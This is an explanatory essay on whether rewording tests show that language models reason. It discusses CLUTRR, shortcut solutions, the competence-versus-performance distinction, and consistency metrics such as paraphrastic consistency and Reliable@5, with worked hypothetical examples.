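To measure how much new wording hurts a model's performance, researchers need several wordings of the same thing. Levy, Seo and colleagues (2017) collected these for questions in *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension*. Their network received a question and a sentence from Wikipedia, and had to mark the words that answered the question or indicate that the sentence contained no answer. Crowd workers wrote about ten question templates for each of 120 relations. For a person's occupation, the templates included "What did [X] do for a living?" and "What is [X]'s job?"

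The researchers reserved one template per relation for the test and trained the network on most of the others. They repeated the test with the same sentences but question templates from the training data, so that only the novelty of the question changed. They measured performance with F1, which combines the share of the network's answers that were right with the share of the available answers that it found. F1 was 86.63 with familiar templates and 83.10 with new ones, a drop of about 3.5 points.

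The task helps to explain this small loss. The network had trained on about eight other wordings of each question, and it started with pre-trained word vectors. The answer was also a single fact stated in one sentence. Sometimes the type of answer is enough to identify it, as when the question begins with "Who" and the sentence mentions only one other person. When Levy and colleagues checked 40 unanswerable examples from another of their experiments, only 14 contained a wrong answer of the right type. One of these paired a question about John McCain's wife with a sentence about Sarah Palin, his running mate.

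Two other results give context for the 3.5 points. In a test on people and things that were new to the network, training on a single template per relation gave an F1 of 75.84, compared with 89.44 for training on many. When the relation was new, F1 was only 39.61, even after training on many templates. The network handled new ways of asking about a familiar relation well, but did much worse on new relations.

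### How CLUTRR builds a story

CLUTRR stories vary in wording and contain facts that a solver has to chain together. *Compositional Language Understanding with Text-based Relational Reasoning* (Sinha, Hamilton and colleagues, 2018) presents a prototype with only two or three fixed sentences for each family relation, such as "A is the wife of B". An LSTM trained on stories with three linked relations scored 100% on new stories of that length, 46.6% on stories with four and 0% on stories with five. The longer stories used the same fixed sentences, so new wording cannot explain the drop.

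For the full version, Sinha and colleagues added thousands of wordings written by crowd workers. A program first generates a random family tree. It then applies fixed rules, such as "a child's child is a grandchild", until it has worked out how everyone is related. Suppose the family includes Jim, his children Tom and Alice, Alice's husband Carl, and their son Bob.

Next, the program picks the relation that the network will have to infer, for example that Jim is Bob's grandfather. To find facts for the story, it works backwards from this relation and repeatedly replaces one fact with two facts that imply it. This is called *backward chaining*:

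| Facts in the story | Chain length *k* |
|---|---|
| Jim is Alice's father. Alice is Bob's mother. | 2 |
| Jim is Tom's father. Tom is Alice's brother. Alice is Bob's mother. | 3 |
| Jim is Tom's father. Tom is Alice's brother. Alice is Carl's wife. Carl is Bob's father. | 4 |

Each replacement adds one fact, so the program can make the chain as long as the researchers want.

The facts then need words. Crowd workers received sets of one, two or three facts and wrote a short story for each set. They had to mention every fact and leave out the relation to be inferred. Other workers reviewed the stories, and the 79% on which all reviewers agreed went into the benchmark. The researchers then replaced the names with slots. Suppose one worker wrote this for the first two facts about Jim's family:

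> [A] taught his son [B] to swim. [B] then taught his sister [C].

And suppose another worker wrote this for the other two:

> [C] asked her husband [D] to pick up his son [E] from school.

The number of possible fact sets grows so quickly with *k* that workers could not cover the longer ones, so the program stitches short pieces together. With the names filled in, the four-fact story is:

> Jim taught his son Tom to swim. Tom then taught his sister Alice. Alice asked her husband Carl to pick up his son Bob from school.

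Bob is Carl's son, so he is also Alice's son. Alice is Tom's sister, so she is also Jim's daughter, which makes Jim Bob's grandfather. The first step assumes that Bob is not Alice's stepson, and assumptions like this make some of the benchmark's answers debatable.

The network gets the two people rather than a written question and chooses among 22 relations, so it can't find clues in a question's phrasing. The researchers also replaced every name with a randomly assigned placeholder so that the network can't associate "Jim" with grandfathers.

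The collection contains 6,016 wordings, an average of 19 for each set of facts, but smaller sets have far more than larger ones. There are about 93 wordings for each single fact, 33 for each pair and fewer than 10 for each set of three.

To measure how much the wordings differ, the researchers took pairs of wordings for the same facts and divided the number of words found in both by the number found in either. The average was 0.201. Without names, the station and phone-call stories from the start share four of their 21 words, which gives a similar score of 0.19. For pairs of neighbouring words, the average in CLUTRR was only 0.0385. These figures weight all words equally, so they do not measure how often a new wording keeps the most important word, such as "son" or "sister".

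For the main test, the researchers kept 20% of the wordings out of training and built the test stories only from those. They also kept out 10% of the rule combinations with three or more facts, but no two-fact combinations, so every individual rule still occurred in training. Some tests also used longer chains, of up to ten facts, after training on chains of two and three.

### How the networks did

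Sinha and colleagues compared six networks that received the text with one that received the facts directly and so didn't have to extract them from sentences. This last network, a *graph attention network*, gets a diagram in which each person is a point and each stated relation is a link. It repeatedly updates its information about each person using its information about the people linked to them.

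The table's first column of figures shows accuracy on ordinary ("clean") stories with two or three facts. For the other two columns, the researchers added unnecessary facts to the training stories, and the figures are averages over tests with and without such facts. The last column uses simple artificial sentences instead of the crowd-written ones.

| Network | Clean stories, crowd-written | Extra facts, crowd-written | Extra facts, simple sentences |
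|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.83 |
| LSTM with averaging | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.82 |
| Relation network | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| MAC | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| BERT | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.58 |
| BERT with an LSTM | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Graph network | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

The relation network and MAC are designed to help with relational reasoning. On clean stories, the graph network was always right, and the best text network, BERT with an LSTM on top, was right two thirds of the time. All the networks, including the graph network, got worse as the chains grew longer.

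With simple sentences, the four text networks without BERT caught up with the graph network, while the two with BERT stayed well behind. The researchers kept BERT's pre-trained weights fixed and trained only the layers on top, so its low scores don't indicate how well a fine-tuned BERT would do, let alone the large language models that researchers later tested on CLUTRR.

People also found the stories hard when they hurried. Crowd workers had up to 30 minutes per puzzle but took 83 seconds on average. They were right 85% of the time with two facts, 77% with three, 48% with four and 41% with six. A second group, given unlimited time and pen and paper, took about six minutes per puzzle and got every one right. The crowd workers presumably knew what a grandfather is, so a wrong answer on a long chain may be a slip and doesn't prove that the solver lacks the rule.

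### When training and test share their wordings

The graph network's perfect score shows that a network can learn to combine the facts once it has them. The text networks may have scored lower because they failed to extract the facts, to combine them, or both. To find out which, Sinha and colleagues ran a control experiment in which the training and test stories used the same wordings but the test still contained new rule combinations. In this experiment, the text networks did about as well as the graph network.

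This looks like strong evidence that new wording was the obstacle, but the researchers changed something else as well. They also used fewer wordings. According to the text of their appendix, they kept 20% of the full set, which would leave about four wordings for each set of facts where there had been 19. A figure caption in the same appendix has 20% fewer wordings instead. Either way, the networks had less variety to learn as well as nothing new to read in the test. The researchers tried two of the four possible arrangements:

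| Set of wordings | New wordings in the test | Same wordings in training and test |
|---|---|---|
| Full | text networks far behind | not reported |
| Reduced | not reported | text networks competitive |

The current results don't show how much of the improvement came from familiar wordings and how much from having fewer of them. Training and testing on the full set would show how much it matters that a wording is new. Training on the reduced set and testing on new wordings would show how much the networks depend on variety in training.

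Sinha and colleagues also give two explanations for the result, which conflict on which of the two scores to trust. In the main text, they attribute the poor scores on the original test to the difficulty of parsing unfamiliar language. In the appendix, they conclude that researchers must keep the wordings separate because networks otherwise exploit the "language layer" to reach the right answer.

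If parsing is the problem, the network is like a rule system that cannot parse the new templates. Its high score with shared wordings then reflects real reasoning, which its low score with new wordings underestimates.

If the network exploits the language layer, the high score is the misleading one. The network might have learned that the swimming template moves one generation down and that the school template moves down one more. It could then add these up to get "grandfather" without tracking who is related to whom. Unlike the phrase system's shortcut, this one would often work for new combinations of familiar templates, so the new rule combinations in the control do not exclude it. It would fail on new templates, as would a network with a parsing problem.

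Asking about a single relation stated in a new wording, such as how Tom is related to Alice, would separate the two explanations better than filling in the two missing arrangements, since both explanations predict that new wordings hurt performance. A network with a parsing problem should fail these questions too. If it answered them correctly but still failed on the chains, parsing the individual facts could not be the whole problem.

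### A shortcut without any words

The graph network receives no text, so it cannot rely on wording, but it relies on a different shortcut, which appeared when Sinha and colleagues added unnecessary facts to the stories. For example, a story may contain a three-fact chain from Jim to Tom to Alice to Bob.

*Supporting facts* create a second route between two people on the chain, which forms a loop in the diagram. For example, the story might add that Jim is married to Mary and that Mary is Alice's mother, so Jim is connected to Alice through Mary as well as through Tom. *Irrelevant facts* branch off from one end of the chain, for instance by giving Bob a sister. *Disconnected facts* concern people with no link to the chain. In every case, Jim is still Bob's grandfather. The table shows the graph network's accuracy.

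| Trained on | Clean | Supporting | Irrelevant | Disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean stories | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Supporting facts | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Irrelevant facts | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Disconnected facts | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.96 |

After training on clean stories, the network fell from a perfect score to 0.24 when the test added supporting facts. The drop is very large even allowing for the considerable variation between runs, with a reported error of 0.2. Sinha and colleagues attribute it to the loops that supporting facts create, but loops are probably not the whole explanation, since irrelevant facts create none and still halved the score. The researchers also write that disconnected facts caused no drop, although they report a fall from 1.00 to 0.80.

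A clean story contains only the facts on the chain, so a network can do well either by finding the route between the two people or by combining every relation it receives. The second method fails when the story mentions a relation that the answer doesn't need. Combining everything counts as a shortcut if the task is to infer family relations from any consistent set of facts. Training on stories with supporting facts raised the score on such stories to 0.98, but the network still answered only half of the stories with irrelevant facts correctly. Sinha and colleagues suggest that it had learned to use every path, including those that lead nowhere.

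By contrast, all four text networks without BERT did better after training on clean stories when the test added supporting or irrelevant facts. The LSTM with attention rose from 0.58 to 0.76 with supporting facts, more than three times the graph network's score. Sinha and colleagues think the extra sentences gave clues about people's sex. Using these clues would be legitimate, because the placeholders do not show who is male or female.

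Rewording the clean stories would not have exposed the graph network's shortcut, nor would it expose a model that relies on the number of facts. A text network could also learn to combine everything it extracts from a story, and it would then pass a test on new wordings as long as the stories were clean.

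## The inference from rewording to reasoning, premise by premise

People often treat a drop on new wordings as evidence that a model does not reason, and a pass as evidence that it does. This argument has three premises:

1. A rewording keeps the facts, the question and the right answer.
2. A model that has learned the relational structure gives the same answer to every rewording.
3. A model that relies on surface patterns fails on new wordings.

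If accuracy drops on new wordings, premises 1 and 2 imply that the model has not learned the structure. If accuracy holds up, premises 1 and 3 imply that the model does not rely on the surface. These inferences have different weak points, so someone who thinks models misread unfamiliar sentences has reason to doubt the first conclusion but not the second.

A pass is also weaker evidence of reasoning than it may seem, because a model can ignore the wording without having learned the structure, like the program that always outputs "grandfather".

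*PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark of failures in how language models use long-term memories, makes the inference from stable results. The researchers paraphrased 50 samples and compared failure rates before and after. For one type of failure, the rate went from 36% to 34% for Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet and from 68% to 76% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers concluded that brittle cues in the wording do not drive the failures. But Gemini's eight-point increase is only four samples out of 50, so a test of this size could easily miss a moderate dependence on wording. The conclusion also depends on premise 3, because a cue that survived the paraphrasing would leave the rates unchanged too.

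### Whether a rewording keeps the right answer

A rewording can make a clear story ambiguous:

> Jim's daughter Alice told Mary that her son Bob was late.

Bob could be Alice's son or Mary's. A model that takes him to be Mary's has not reasoned badly, but the scoring counts its answer as wrong.

A rewording can also hint at the answer. If the story begins with "Old Jim", the adjective favours "grandfather" over "uncle" before the model has read about anyone else. Sinha and colleagues warned their crowd workers about a more blatant leak. In their example, Vincent is Tim's son and Martha is Tim's wife, and the solver had to infer that Martha is Vincent's mother. The bad story they showed the workers, "Vincent is married at Tim and his mother is Martha", garbles one fact and states the answer outright.

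Clues about sex are harder to control. When a placeholder replaces Jim's name, "his daughter" still shows that he is a man, but "Alice's parent" does not, so the solver can't choose between "grandfather" and "grandmother". Two wordings can therefore express the same family relations but differ in whether they determine the answer.

Ambiguity lowers scores and makes a sound model look worse than it is, while leaks raise scores and can hide a real failure. If a set of rewordings contains both, the overall score may stay the same only because the two effects cancel.

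Rewordings often also change the length of a story and the order of its facts. In their 2024 survey of reasoning in language models, Mondorf and Plank describe tests in which GPT-4 and other models of the time had significant difficulty when the facts came in a different order from the steps of the proof. If a rewording also reorders the facts, a drop in performance could come from the new wording or the new order.

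This premise is the easiest of the three to secure with careful work, and researchers can deal with most of these problems. People can check each rewording against the list of facts, as the reviewers of the CLUTRR stories did. They will catch missing facts and nonsense more reliably than faint statistical clues, which no single story reveals. To control for order and length, researchers can take one family and write a version with only the order changed, a version with only a neutral sentence added, and a full rewording. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* uses a control of this sort to separate reordering from rephrasing. Having people answer both versions also helps, because a drop in their accuracy suggests that the new wording is harder or less clear.

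### Whether a model can know the structure and still fail

The premise that a competent model answers all rewordings alike is false for people. Consider this sentence:

> The boy the woman Jim fathered bore was Bob.

Jim fathered the woman and she bore the boy, so Jim is Bob's grandfather. Many people who find the station story trivial will have to read this several times, and some will get it wrong even though they know what a grandfather is.

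Cognitive scientists describe such cases by distinguishing *competence* from *performance*, as the linguist Noam Chomsky did in 1965. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, defines competence as a system's underlying knowledge and performance as what the system does when prompted to use it. English speakers occasionally say "I swimmed yesterday" although they know the past tense of "swim", and they lose track of nested clauses because their memory and attention are limited. By contrast, an English speaker who can't follow a sentence in Mandarin lacks the relevant knowledge.

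Firestone argues that researchers should find out whether a failure reflects missing knowledge or an obstacle to showing it by removing the suspected obstacle and testing again. Infants drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but poor motor control could explain this. In a test that required only looking, infants stared longer at objects that seemed to float than at supported ones, which suggests that they expected the floating objects to fall. The same approach can confirm a lack of knowledge. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to speak, perhaps because their vocal tracts are unsuited to it, so researchers tried teaching sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. He learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar.

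Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, apply the distinction to language models. To avoid attributing knowledge to a machine, they define competence as the computational capacity to meet the standard for a task under ideal conditions. They think researchers are quick to doubt a model's successes but too quick to treat its failures as evidence that it lacks competence. They call the latter *auxiliary oversight*, because researchers overlook obstacles that are not part of the ability under test.

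One such obstacle is the way researchers ask for an answer. To test whether a model tracks grammar, they can ask it which of two sentences is better English, or compare the probabilities it assigns to the sentences. Millière and Rathkopf cite work by Hu and Frank in which comparing probabilities often gave better results. The model had the grammatical knowledge but had trouble using it to answer an explicit question.

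Limited computation can also cause a poor score. On the ordering problems in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 averaged 77.1% accuracy with reasoning switched off and 99.9% at high reasoning effort. The problems had between 4 and 1,024 names and kept their original wording. Because the same model solved nearly all of the same problems at high effort, its lower score did not show that it was unable to solve them.

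A third obstacle is interference within the model. Researchers trained a small network on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. The network learned a general method, but its test scores stayed low until further training removed the answers it had memorized. A model of family stories could likewise have learned the rules for combining relations and still get a question wrong because a telltale phrase influences its output more than those rules do.

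These obstacles also distort comparisons with people. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experiment in which people did better than language models on nested sentences. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When another researcher, Andrew Lampinen, put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

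Researchers can agree that performance dropped and still disagree about why. Webb and colleagues had found that language models matched or surpassed average human performance on analogies between strings of letters. Lewis and Mitchell then rearranged the alphabet, saw the models do worse, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new version required counting letter positions, which the models could not do reliably without tools. Millière and Rathkopf think this could explain why the models did worse. They note that people also have to keep count, but can look back at the rearranged alphabet while doing so.

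A good reply to all this is that reading is part of the task. In *The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap*, Pashby (2026) compared models on family problems stated in ordinary words and in invented words with definitions. He accepts that a model might misinterpret the invented words and then combine the resulting facts correctly. But he argues that interpreting the words is part of solving the problem, so a model that misinterprets them has not shown an ability independent of presentation.

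The two sides are partly talking about different things. Pashby's conclusion concerns the whole system, from reading the problem to giving the answer, while the objection about misreading concerns one step within it. A misread sentence and a bad inference are equally harmful to someone who relies on a model to answer questions about documents, but anyone who wants to know whether training has produced general rules for combining relations needs to distinguish the two. A drop in performance on fair rewordings is strong evidence that a model has not mastered the whole task, but it does not show which part the model has failed to master.

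The appeal to hidden competence can also go too far, since a defender can blame almost any failure on some obstacle. Millière and Rathkopf require that the obstacle reduce performance and be conceptually separate from the ability in question. Reading unfamiliar sentences is separate from combining relations but is part of answering questions about stories. To support the claim that a model only misread a story, a researcher should give it the facts in plain form and check whether its answers recover.

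### Whether a model can rely on the surface and still pass

Premise 3 is plausible for the phrase system, which outputs "grandfather" when it finds "had promised her son", but much less plausible for broader patterns. For example, a hypothetical counting system counts family words without tracking who is related to whom. It counts each "son", "daughter", "mother" or "father" as one parent-child link. If there are two such links and the question is about a man, it outputs "grandfather". If there is one parent-child link and one "brother" or "sister", it outputs "uncle".

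This system gets the station story and the phone-call story right, although they share almost no words. It even passes the sensitivity test in which "daughter" becomes "sister". It fails here:

> Jim drove his daughter Alice and his son Bob to the station.

Alice is Bob's sister, but the counting system counts two parent-child links and outputs "grandmother". Rewording the original stories can't expose this shortcut, so researchers have to change how the relations are arranged.

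Millière and Rathkopf judge competence by how general and flexible a method is, so a broad pattern matcher may still count as competent. A giant look-up table of memorized sums would not make a model competent at addition, but a general method would, even one that no human uses. The counting system falls short because it fails on ordinary families, not because its method differs from human reasoning.

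A model may also rely only partly on the surface. The logistic regression described earlier gives most of the weight to a telltale phrase but still answers correctly when the phrase is missing. Under Premise 3, reliance on the surface is all or nothing, which leaves out this possibility.

The held-out wordings may also share a cue with the training wordings. If one person writes all the templates and always introduces the oldest relative first, the order of the names is a clue in both. Using many writers helps, but they may still share habits. Sinha and colleagues showed their crowd workers a sample of a good story, in which John is "the proud father of the lovely Sylvia". Such a sample can shape what people write, as it did in the natural language inference datasets. Sinha and colleagues divided the wordings, but that does not by itself stop one worker's habits from appearing in both training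 and test. Researchers can reduce this risk by having a separate group write the test templates without seeing the training templates.

For a pre-trained model, the training text may also contain thousands of sentences similar to a supposedly new wording.

Finally, the shortcut may lie in the structure of the problem. The ordering problems in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* contain such a shortcut, as the researchers acknowledge. Each problem describes a line of people through statements about neighbours, such as "Amy is in front of Bob", then asks whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. A solver can answer from one sentence that mentions the person at the front, without working through the whole chain, because that person is never behind anyone. If Amy is at one end and is in front of Bob, she must be in front of everybody.

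This shortcut still works if the sentence is changed to "Bob is behind Amy" or a thousand people are added to the line. The researchers therefore do not treat success on long lines as proof that a model followed the chain. Asking about two people in the middle would be more informative, because a single sentence about either of them is usually not enough to answer the question.

### Crossing new wordings with new combinations

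Researchers can answer many of these objections by independently varying whether the wording occurred in training and whether the combination of rules did. Suppose they train a network from scratch on stories with three facts each. The training stories include every rule but leave out some combinations of rules. The test stories also have three facts each, so new combinations don't involve longer chains. The invented results below are percentages of correct answers.

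| | Familiar combination | New combination |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar wording** | 96 | 94 |
| **New wording** | 61 | 60 |

This network's score falls by about 35 points on new wordings but hardly at all on new combinations. As with CLUTRR's text networks, we can't tell from the scores alone whether the network misreads the new sentences or combines facts by a method that depends on familiar templates.

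Direct questions about single facts help to decide between these explanations. Suppose the network gets 99% of them right in familiar wordings and 85% in new ones. To answer a question about the whole chain, it has to read all three facts correctly. If its errors are independent, the chances of doing so are:

familiar wording: 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.97

new wording: 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.61

In familiar wordings, the model reads all three facts correctly 97% of the time and gets 96% of the answers right, so when it reads the facts correctly, it almost always combines them correctly. If it combines them just as well in new wordings, its accuracy should be about 0.61 × 0.99, or 61%, assuming that a misread fact always leads to a wrong answer. That matches the table, so misreading alone can explain the drop. Modest difficulty with single sentences can therefore greatly reduce accuracy on a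 chain of facts, and the loss grows with each added fact.

Suppose the network also gets 99% of the direct questions right in new wordings. If misreading were its only source of error, it would then get about 96% of the chains right, but it gets 61%. This would be much stronger evidence that the network relies on wording, because it can extract each fact from an unfamiliar sentence but combines the facts reliably only when the templates are familiar.

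The calculation is only a rough guide. Some misreadings are harmless, such as taking a daughter for a son in the middle of the chain, so the true accuracy could be higher than predicted. A direct question may also lead a network to extract a fact it would otherwise miss.

Other networks might produce quite different patterns:

| Invented network | Familiar wording, familiar combination | New wording, familiar combination | Familiar wording, new combination | New wording, new combination |
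|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 96 | 94 | 95 | 93 |
| Combination-bound | 96 | 94 | 42 | 41 |
| Overloaded | 96 | 90 | 91 | 55 |

The even network's results are what we would expect from a system that reads well and applies its rules generally. But the network could still be relying on a shortcut in the stories' structure, so the researchers should also test it on stories with unnecessary facts added and the relations rearranged.

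The combination-bound network passes an ordinary rewording test, losing only two points. But it has apparently learned an answer for each familiar combination without learning to chain the rules. Anyone who tested only new wordings could easily mistake it for the even network.

The overloaded network scores well with either kind of novelty alone but not with both. If the two losses were independent, it would score about 85% in the last column (96 × 90/96 × 91/96). Its actual score is much lower, which might mean that it relies on familiar wording to handle unfamiliar combinations and on familiar combinations to handle unfamiliar wording, or that the two difficulties together exceed what it can process at once. If the network can write out intermediate steps, allowing it more of them would help distinguish these explanations.

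CLUTRR's main test with held-out combinations corresponds to the last column. Its control with shared wordings also changed the variety of wordings, so the two do not make up a full comparison of this kind. Pashby also recommends testing the choice of answer word. A model that outputs "grandchild" when the scoring accepts only "grandson" or "granddaughter" may have read and combined the facts correctly.

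Researchers can also fine-tune a pre-trained model on some templates and test it on others, but the model may have already seen the wording of the test templates in pre-training.

### Sceptical, favourable and graded views

Researchers also disagree about what good results would mean. In Quanta Magazine's July 2026 essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati offers the working hypothesis that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval" from their training text, which he places between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. On this view, the intermediate text makes a suitable answer more likely, much as mumbling to yourself can jog your memory, but it doesn't record how the model arrived at that answer.

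In 2025, Kambhampati's laboratory found that replacing a model's correct written steps with incorrect or irrelevant ones did not reduce its performance on a formal reasoning task. This is good evidence that the steps need not describe the computation behind the answer, but it does not show that the computation was retrieval. Mondorf and Plank concluded in their survey that earlier models tend to rely on surface patterns and correlations in their training data, but the survey predates reasoning models.

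Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, defends the favourable view in the same essay. He describes the company's model as "reasoning like a human would" and cites its solution, in May 2026, of the unit distance problem, a well-known open problem in mathematics. He attributes some earlier negative results to a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete. The proof is hard to explain as a match to a familiar template, but one success on a hard problem does not show that a model reliably solves easy problems when they are worded unusually. Outsiders also cannot easily check Bubeck's claim about how the model reasons, because OpenAI released a rewritten summary of the model's intermediate text and not the original.

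A rewording test may not settle this disagreement. Kambhampati attributes the progress of newer models largely to more examples and better reward signals, and enough examples would cover most ordinary ways of telling a family story. His hypothesis and Bubeck's would then both predict that a model passes the test. Their predictions are more likely to differ on problems far from anything in the training text, where retrieval should fail sooner than a general method.

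On the graded view, the useful question is where a model works and how reliably. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, wants a system to "apply an algorithm reliably", whether or not people call this reasoning. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* turns a similar idea into a method. The researchers define a family of problems governed by one rule, make the problems larger and reword them, and map where the answers stay correct. They call this map a *competence profile*. The models they tested did reasonably well on problems up to a certain size and were less reliable on larger ones.

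The researchers use "competence" only for a model that answers correctly at every size and in every equivalent wording. A finite test can show that a model falls short of this standard but not that it meets it. People would fall short too, as the hurried crowd workers did on CLUTRR's longer chains. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls it a form of bias to hold models to a standard that people would not meet. This objection is strong when the question is whether a model reasons as well as a person, but much weaker when someone needs to know how far to trust its answers.

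## Measuring how far answers depend on wording

Suppose two models answer questions about the same family stories. Each story comes in eight wordings, and the only possible answers are "grandfather" and "uncle". Both models are right 80% of the time, averaged over all stories and wordings. The steady model gets 80% of the stories right in every wording and the other 20% wrong in every wording. The erratic model has an 80% chance of being right on each wording of a story, independent of its results on the other seven.

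If we pick a story and two of its wordings at random, the steady model always gives the same answer to both. The erratic model does so 68% of the time, when it is right twice (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) or wrong twice (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). The erratic model is right in all eight wordings on only about 17% of the stories (0.8⁸).

| | Steady model | Erratic model |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 80% | 80% |
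| Same answer in two wordings | 100% | 68% |
| Right in all eight wordings | 80% | 17% |
| Right in at least one wording | 80% | almost 100% |

Both models also score about 80% on each template, so comparing the templates' averages would not reveal the difference. Researchers have to compare each model's answers to the same story across wordings. Even a model whose answers stay the same may rely on a shortcut that rewording doesn't affect, as the counting system did.

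### Paraphrastic consistency

Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How Often Are Errors in Natural Language Reasoning Due to Paraphrastic Variability?*, define *paraphrastic consistency* (PC) as the probability that a model is either right on both or wrong on both of two wordings of the same problem. If θ is the share of a problem's wordings that the model gets right, two random wordings are both right with probability θ² and both wrong with probability (1 − θ)². PC is the average over all problems:

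PC = average of [θ² + (1 − θ)²]

The steady model has a θ of 1 or 0 on every story, so its PC is 1. The erratic model has a θ of 0.8 on every story, so its PC is 0.68, the lowest possible value at 80% accuracy. The minimum PC for a model with accuracy A is 1 − 2A(1 − A), which is 0.5 at 50% accuracy and 0.905 at 95%. A PC of 0.91 therefore indicates fairly steady answers at 80% accuracy but is close to the minimum at 95%.

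Srikanth and colleagues also account for accuracy by splitting the variation in correctness into a part due to wording and a part due to differences in problem difficulty. The share due to wording is (1 − PC) / [2A(1 − A)], where A is accuracy. It is 0% for the steady model, 100% for the erratic one, and 31% for a model with 80% accuracy and a PC of 0.9.

PC measures whether a model stays right or stays wrong when the wording changes. With only two possible answers, this is the same as measuring whether the answer stays the same. But CLUTRR has 22 possible relations, so a model could wrongly answer "uncle" for one wording and "brother" for another and still count as consistent.

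The researchers took 1,000 problems from four existing datasets. In three of these, the model decides whether an extra sentence makes a conclusion more or less likely. For example, a woman throws a bowling ball, and the conclusion is that she is getting a strike. If the extra sentence is that the ball falls in the gutter first, the conclusion becomes less likely. In the fourth dataset, the model chooses the more plausible of two explanations for a pair of events.

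Crowd workers rewrote only the extra sentence or the explanations and left the rest of the problem unchanged. Each problem went to three workers, who each wrote three versions. As they wrote, the screen showed how much their wording overlapped with the original. One of the researchers then checked every version, and 7,782 passed.

The paraphrases did not have to mean exactly the same as the originals, as long as the right answer stayed the same. For example, "The man got a discount" could become "The man saved 10% with a coupon". Added details like these can make the inference slightly easier or harder, so they may cause some of the inconsistency.

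The most accurate model, a fine-tuned RoBERTa, had a PC of around 0.9, and no model combined high accuracy with high consistency. On three of the four datasets, RoBERTa was more consistent on machine-written rewordings than on human ones. The machine-written ones stayed closer to the original wording, so a test that uses only those may overstate a model's consistency.

Srikanth and colleagues also checked whether annotation artefacts explained the inconsistency. They trained a model on the extra sentences alone and separated the problems it got right, which were more likely to contain an artefact, from those it got wrong. On problems derived from SNLI, the full model's PC was 0.91 for the first group and 0.84 for the second, so artefacts of this kind cannot be the whole explanation.

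More pre-training raised both accuracy and consistency. Models fine-tuned on 5% or less of the examples gave the same answer to everything, so they were highly consistent but only about 50% accurate. With more fine-tuning, as models learned to distinguish between problems, their accuracy rose but their answers began to vary with the wording.

### Right in every wording

*Worst-case accuracy* can mean a model's accuracy on its worst template, or the share of problems it gets right in every wording. The erratic model scores about 80% on the first measure and 17% on the second. The second measure also depends on the number of wordings. The erratic model would score 41% with four and 3% with sixteen, so scores on it from studies with different numbers of wordings are not directly comparable.

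*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions reworded by GPT-4.1-mini. Average accuracy typically changed by no more than 5 percentage points. But for up to 23% of questions, the result on the original wording differed from the most common result across wordings, and up to 47% produced conflicting results.

Some of these conflicts are between a wrong answer and no answer, because factual questions can also be scored as "not attempted". On the SimpleQA benchmark, the original result for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 differed from the most common one on 21.8% of questions. The model was right on 9.1% of the original questions, and "correct" was the most common result for 6.8%. Changes to or from a right answer can therefore account for at most 15.9 percentage points, so at least 5.9 points must come from switches between answering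 wrongly and not answering.

*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with more than twenty models, removes the dependence on the number of wordings by estimating the chance that a model is right on all of *k* wordings chosen at random. If a model gets 6 of 8 wordings right, 6 of the 56 possible sets of five wordings contain only right answers, so the chance of five right answers is 6/56, or 11%. Reliable@5 is the average of this chance over all questions, and Access@5 is the average chance of at least one right answer in five.

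Reliable@5 and Access@5 ranked the models in opposite orders in 53% of 118 pairs with nearly equal average accuracy across wordings. Most of these reversals were small, and both differences exceeded 2 points in only 11 pairs. In the largest reversal, between two Meta models on the multiple-choice knowledge test MMLU, LLaMA-3 8B was 10.0 points ahead of LLaMA-3.1 8B on Reliable@5 but 9.3 points behind on Access@5. Someone who can check answers and try again might prefer the model with the higher Access@5, while someone who has to trust a single answer would want the one with the higher Reliable@5.

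A model can also answer the same prompt correctly once and incorrectly the next time, because language models often choose their words partly at random. To separate this randomness from the effect of wording, the researchers collected five answers to each wording. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, two answers from Alibaba's Qwen-3 8B differed in correctness 6.6% of the time with the same wording and 17.2% of the time with different wordings. Different wordings produced more disagreement in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. In the remaining combination, the model got only about 1% of the questions right.

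Writing out intermediate steps did not always make answers more consistent across wordings. When the researchers switched on the reasoning mode of six Qwen3 models, all six answered a larger share of school mathematics problems correctly in every wording. On MMLU, the share of questions answered correctly in every wording fell by 10.9 points on average, while ordinary accuracy fell by only 3.0. The largest of these models has 32 billion parameters and all date from 2025, so the result may not hold for current leading models.

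### Comparing two wordings story by story

Accuracy on two wordings can differ by chance. Suppose a model answers 100 stories, each in wording A and wording B:

| | Right in B | Wrong in B |
|---|---|---|
| **Right in A** | 70 | 14 |
| **Wrong in A** | 4 | 12 |

Of 100 stories, the model answers 84 correctly in wording A and 74 in wording B. The *paired gap* is the difference between these accuracies on the same stories, here 10 percentage points. The model answers 14 stories correctly only in wording A and 4 only in wording B, so the gap equals (14 − 4) / 100. The other 82 stories have the same result in both wordings and don't affect the gap.

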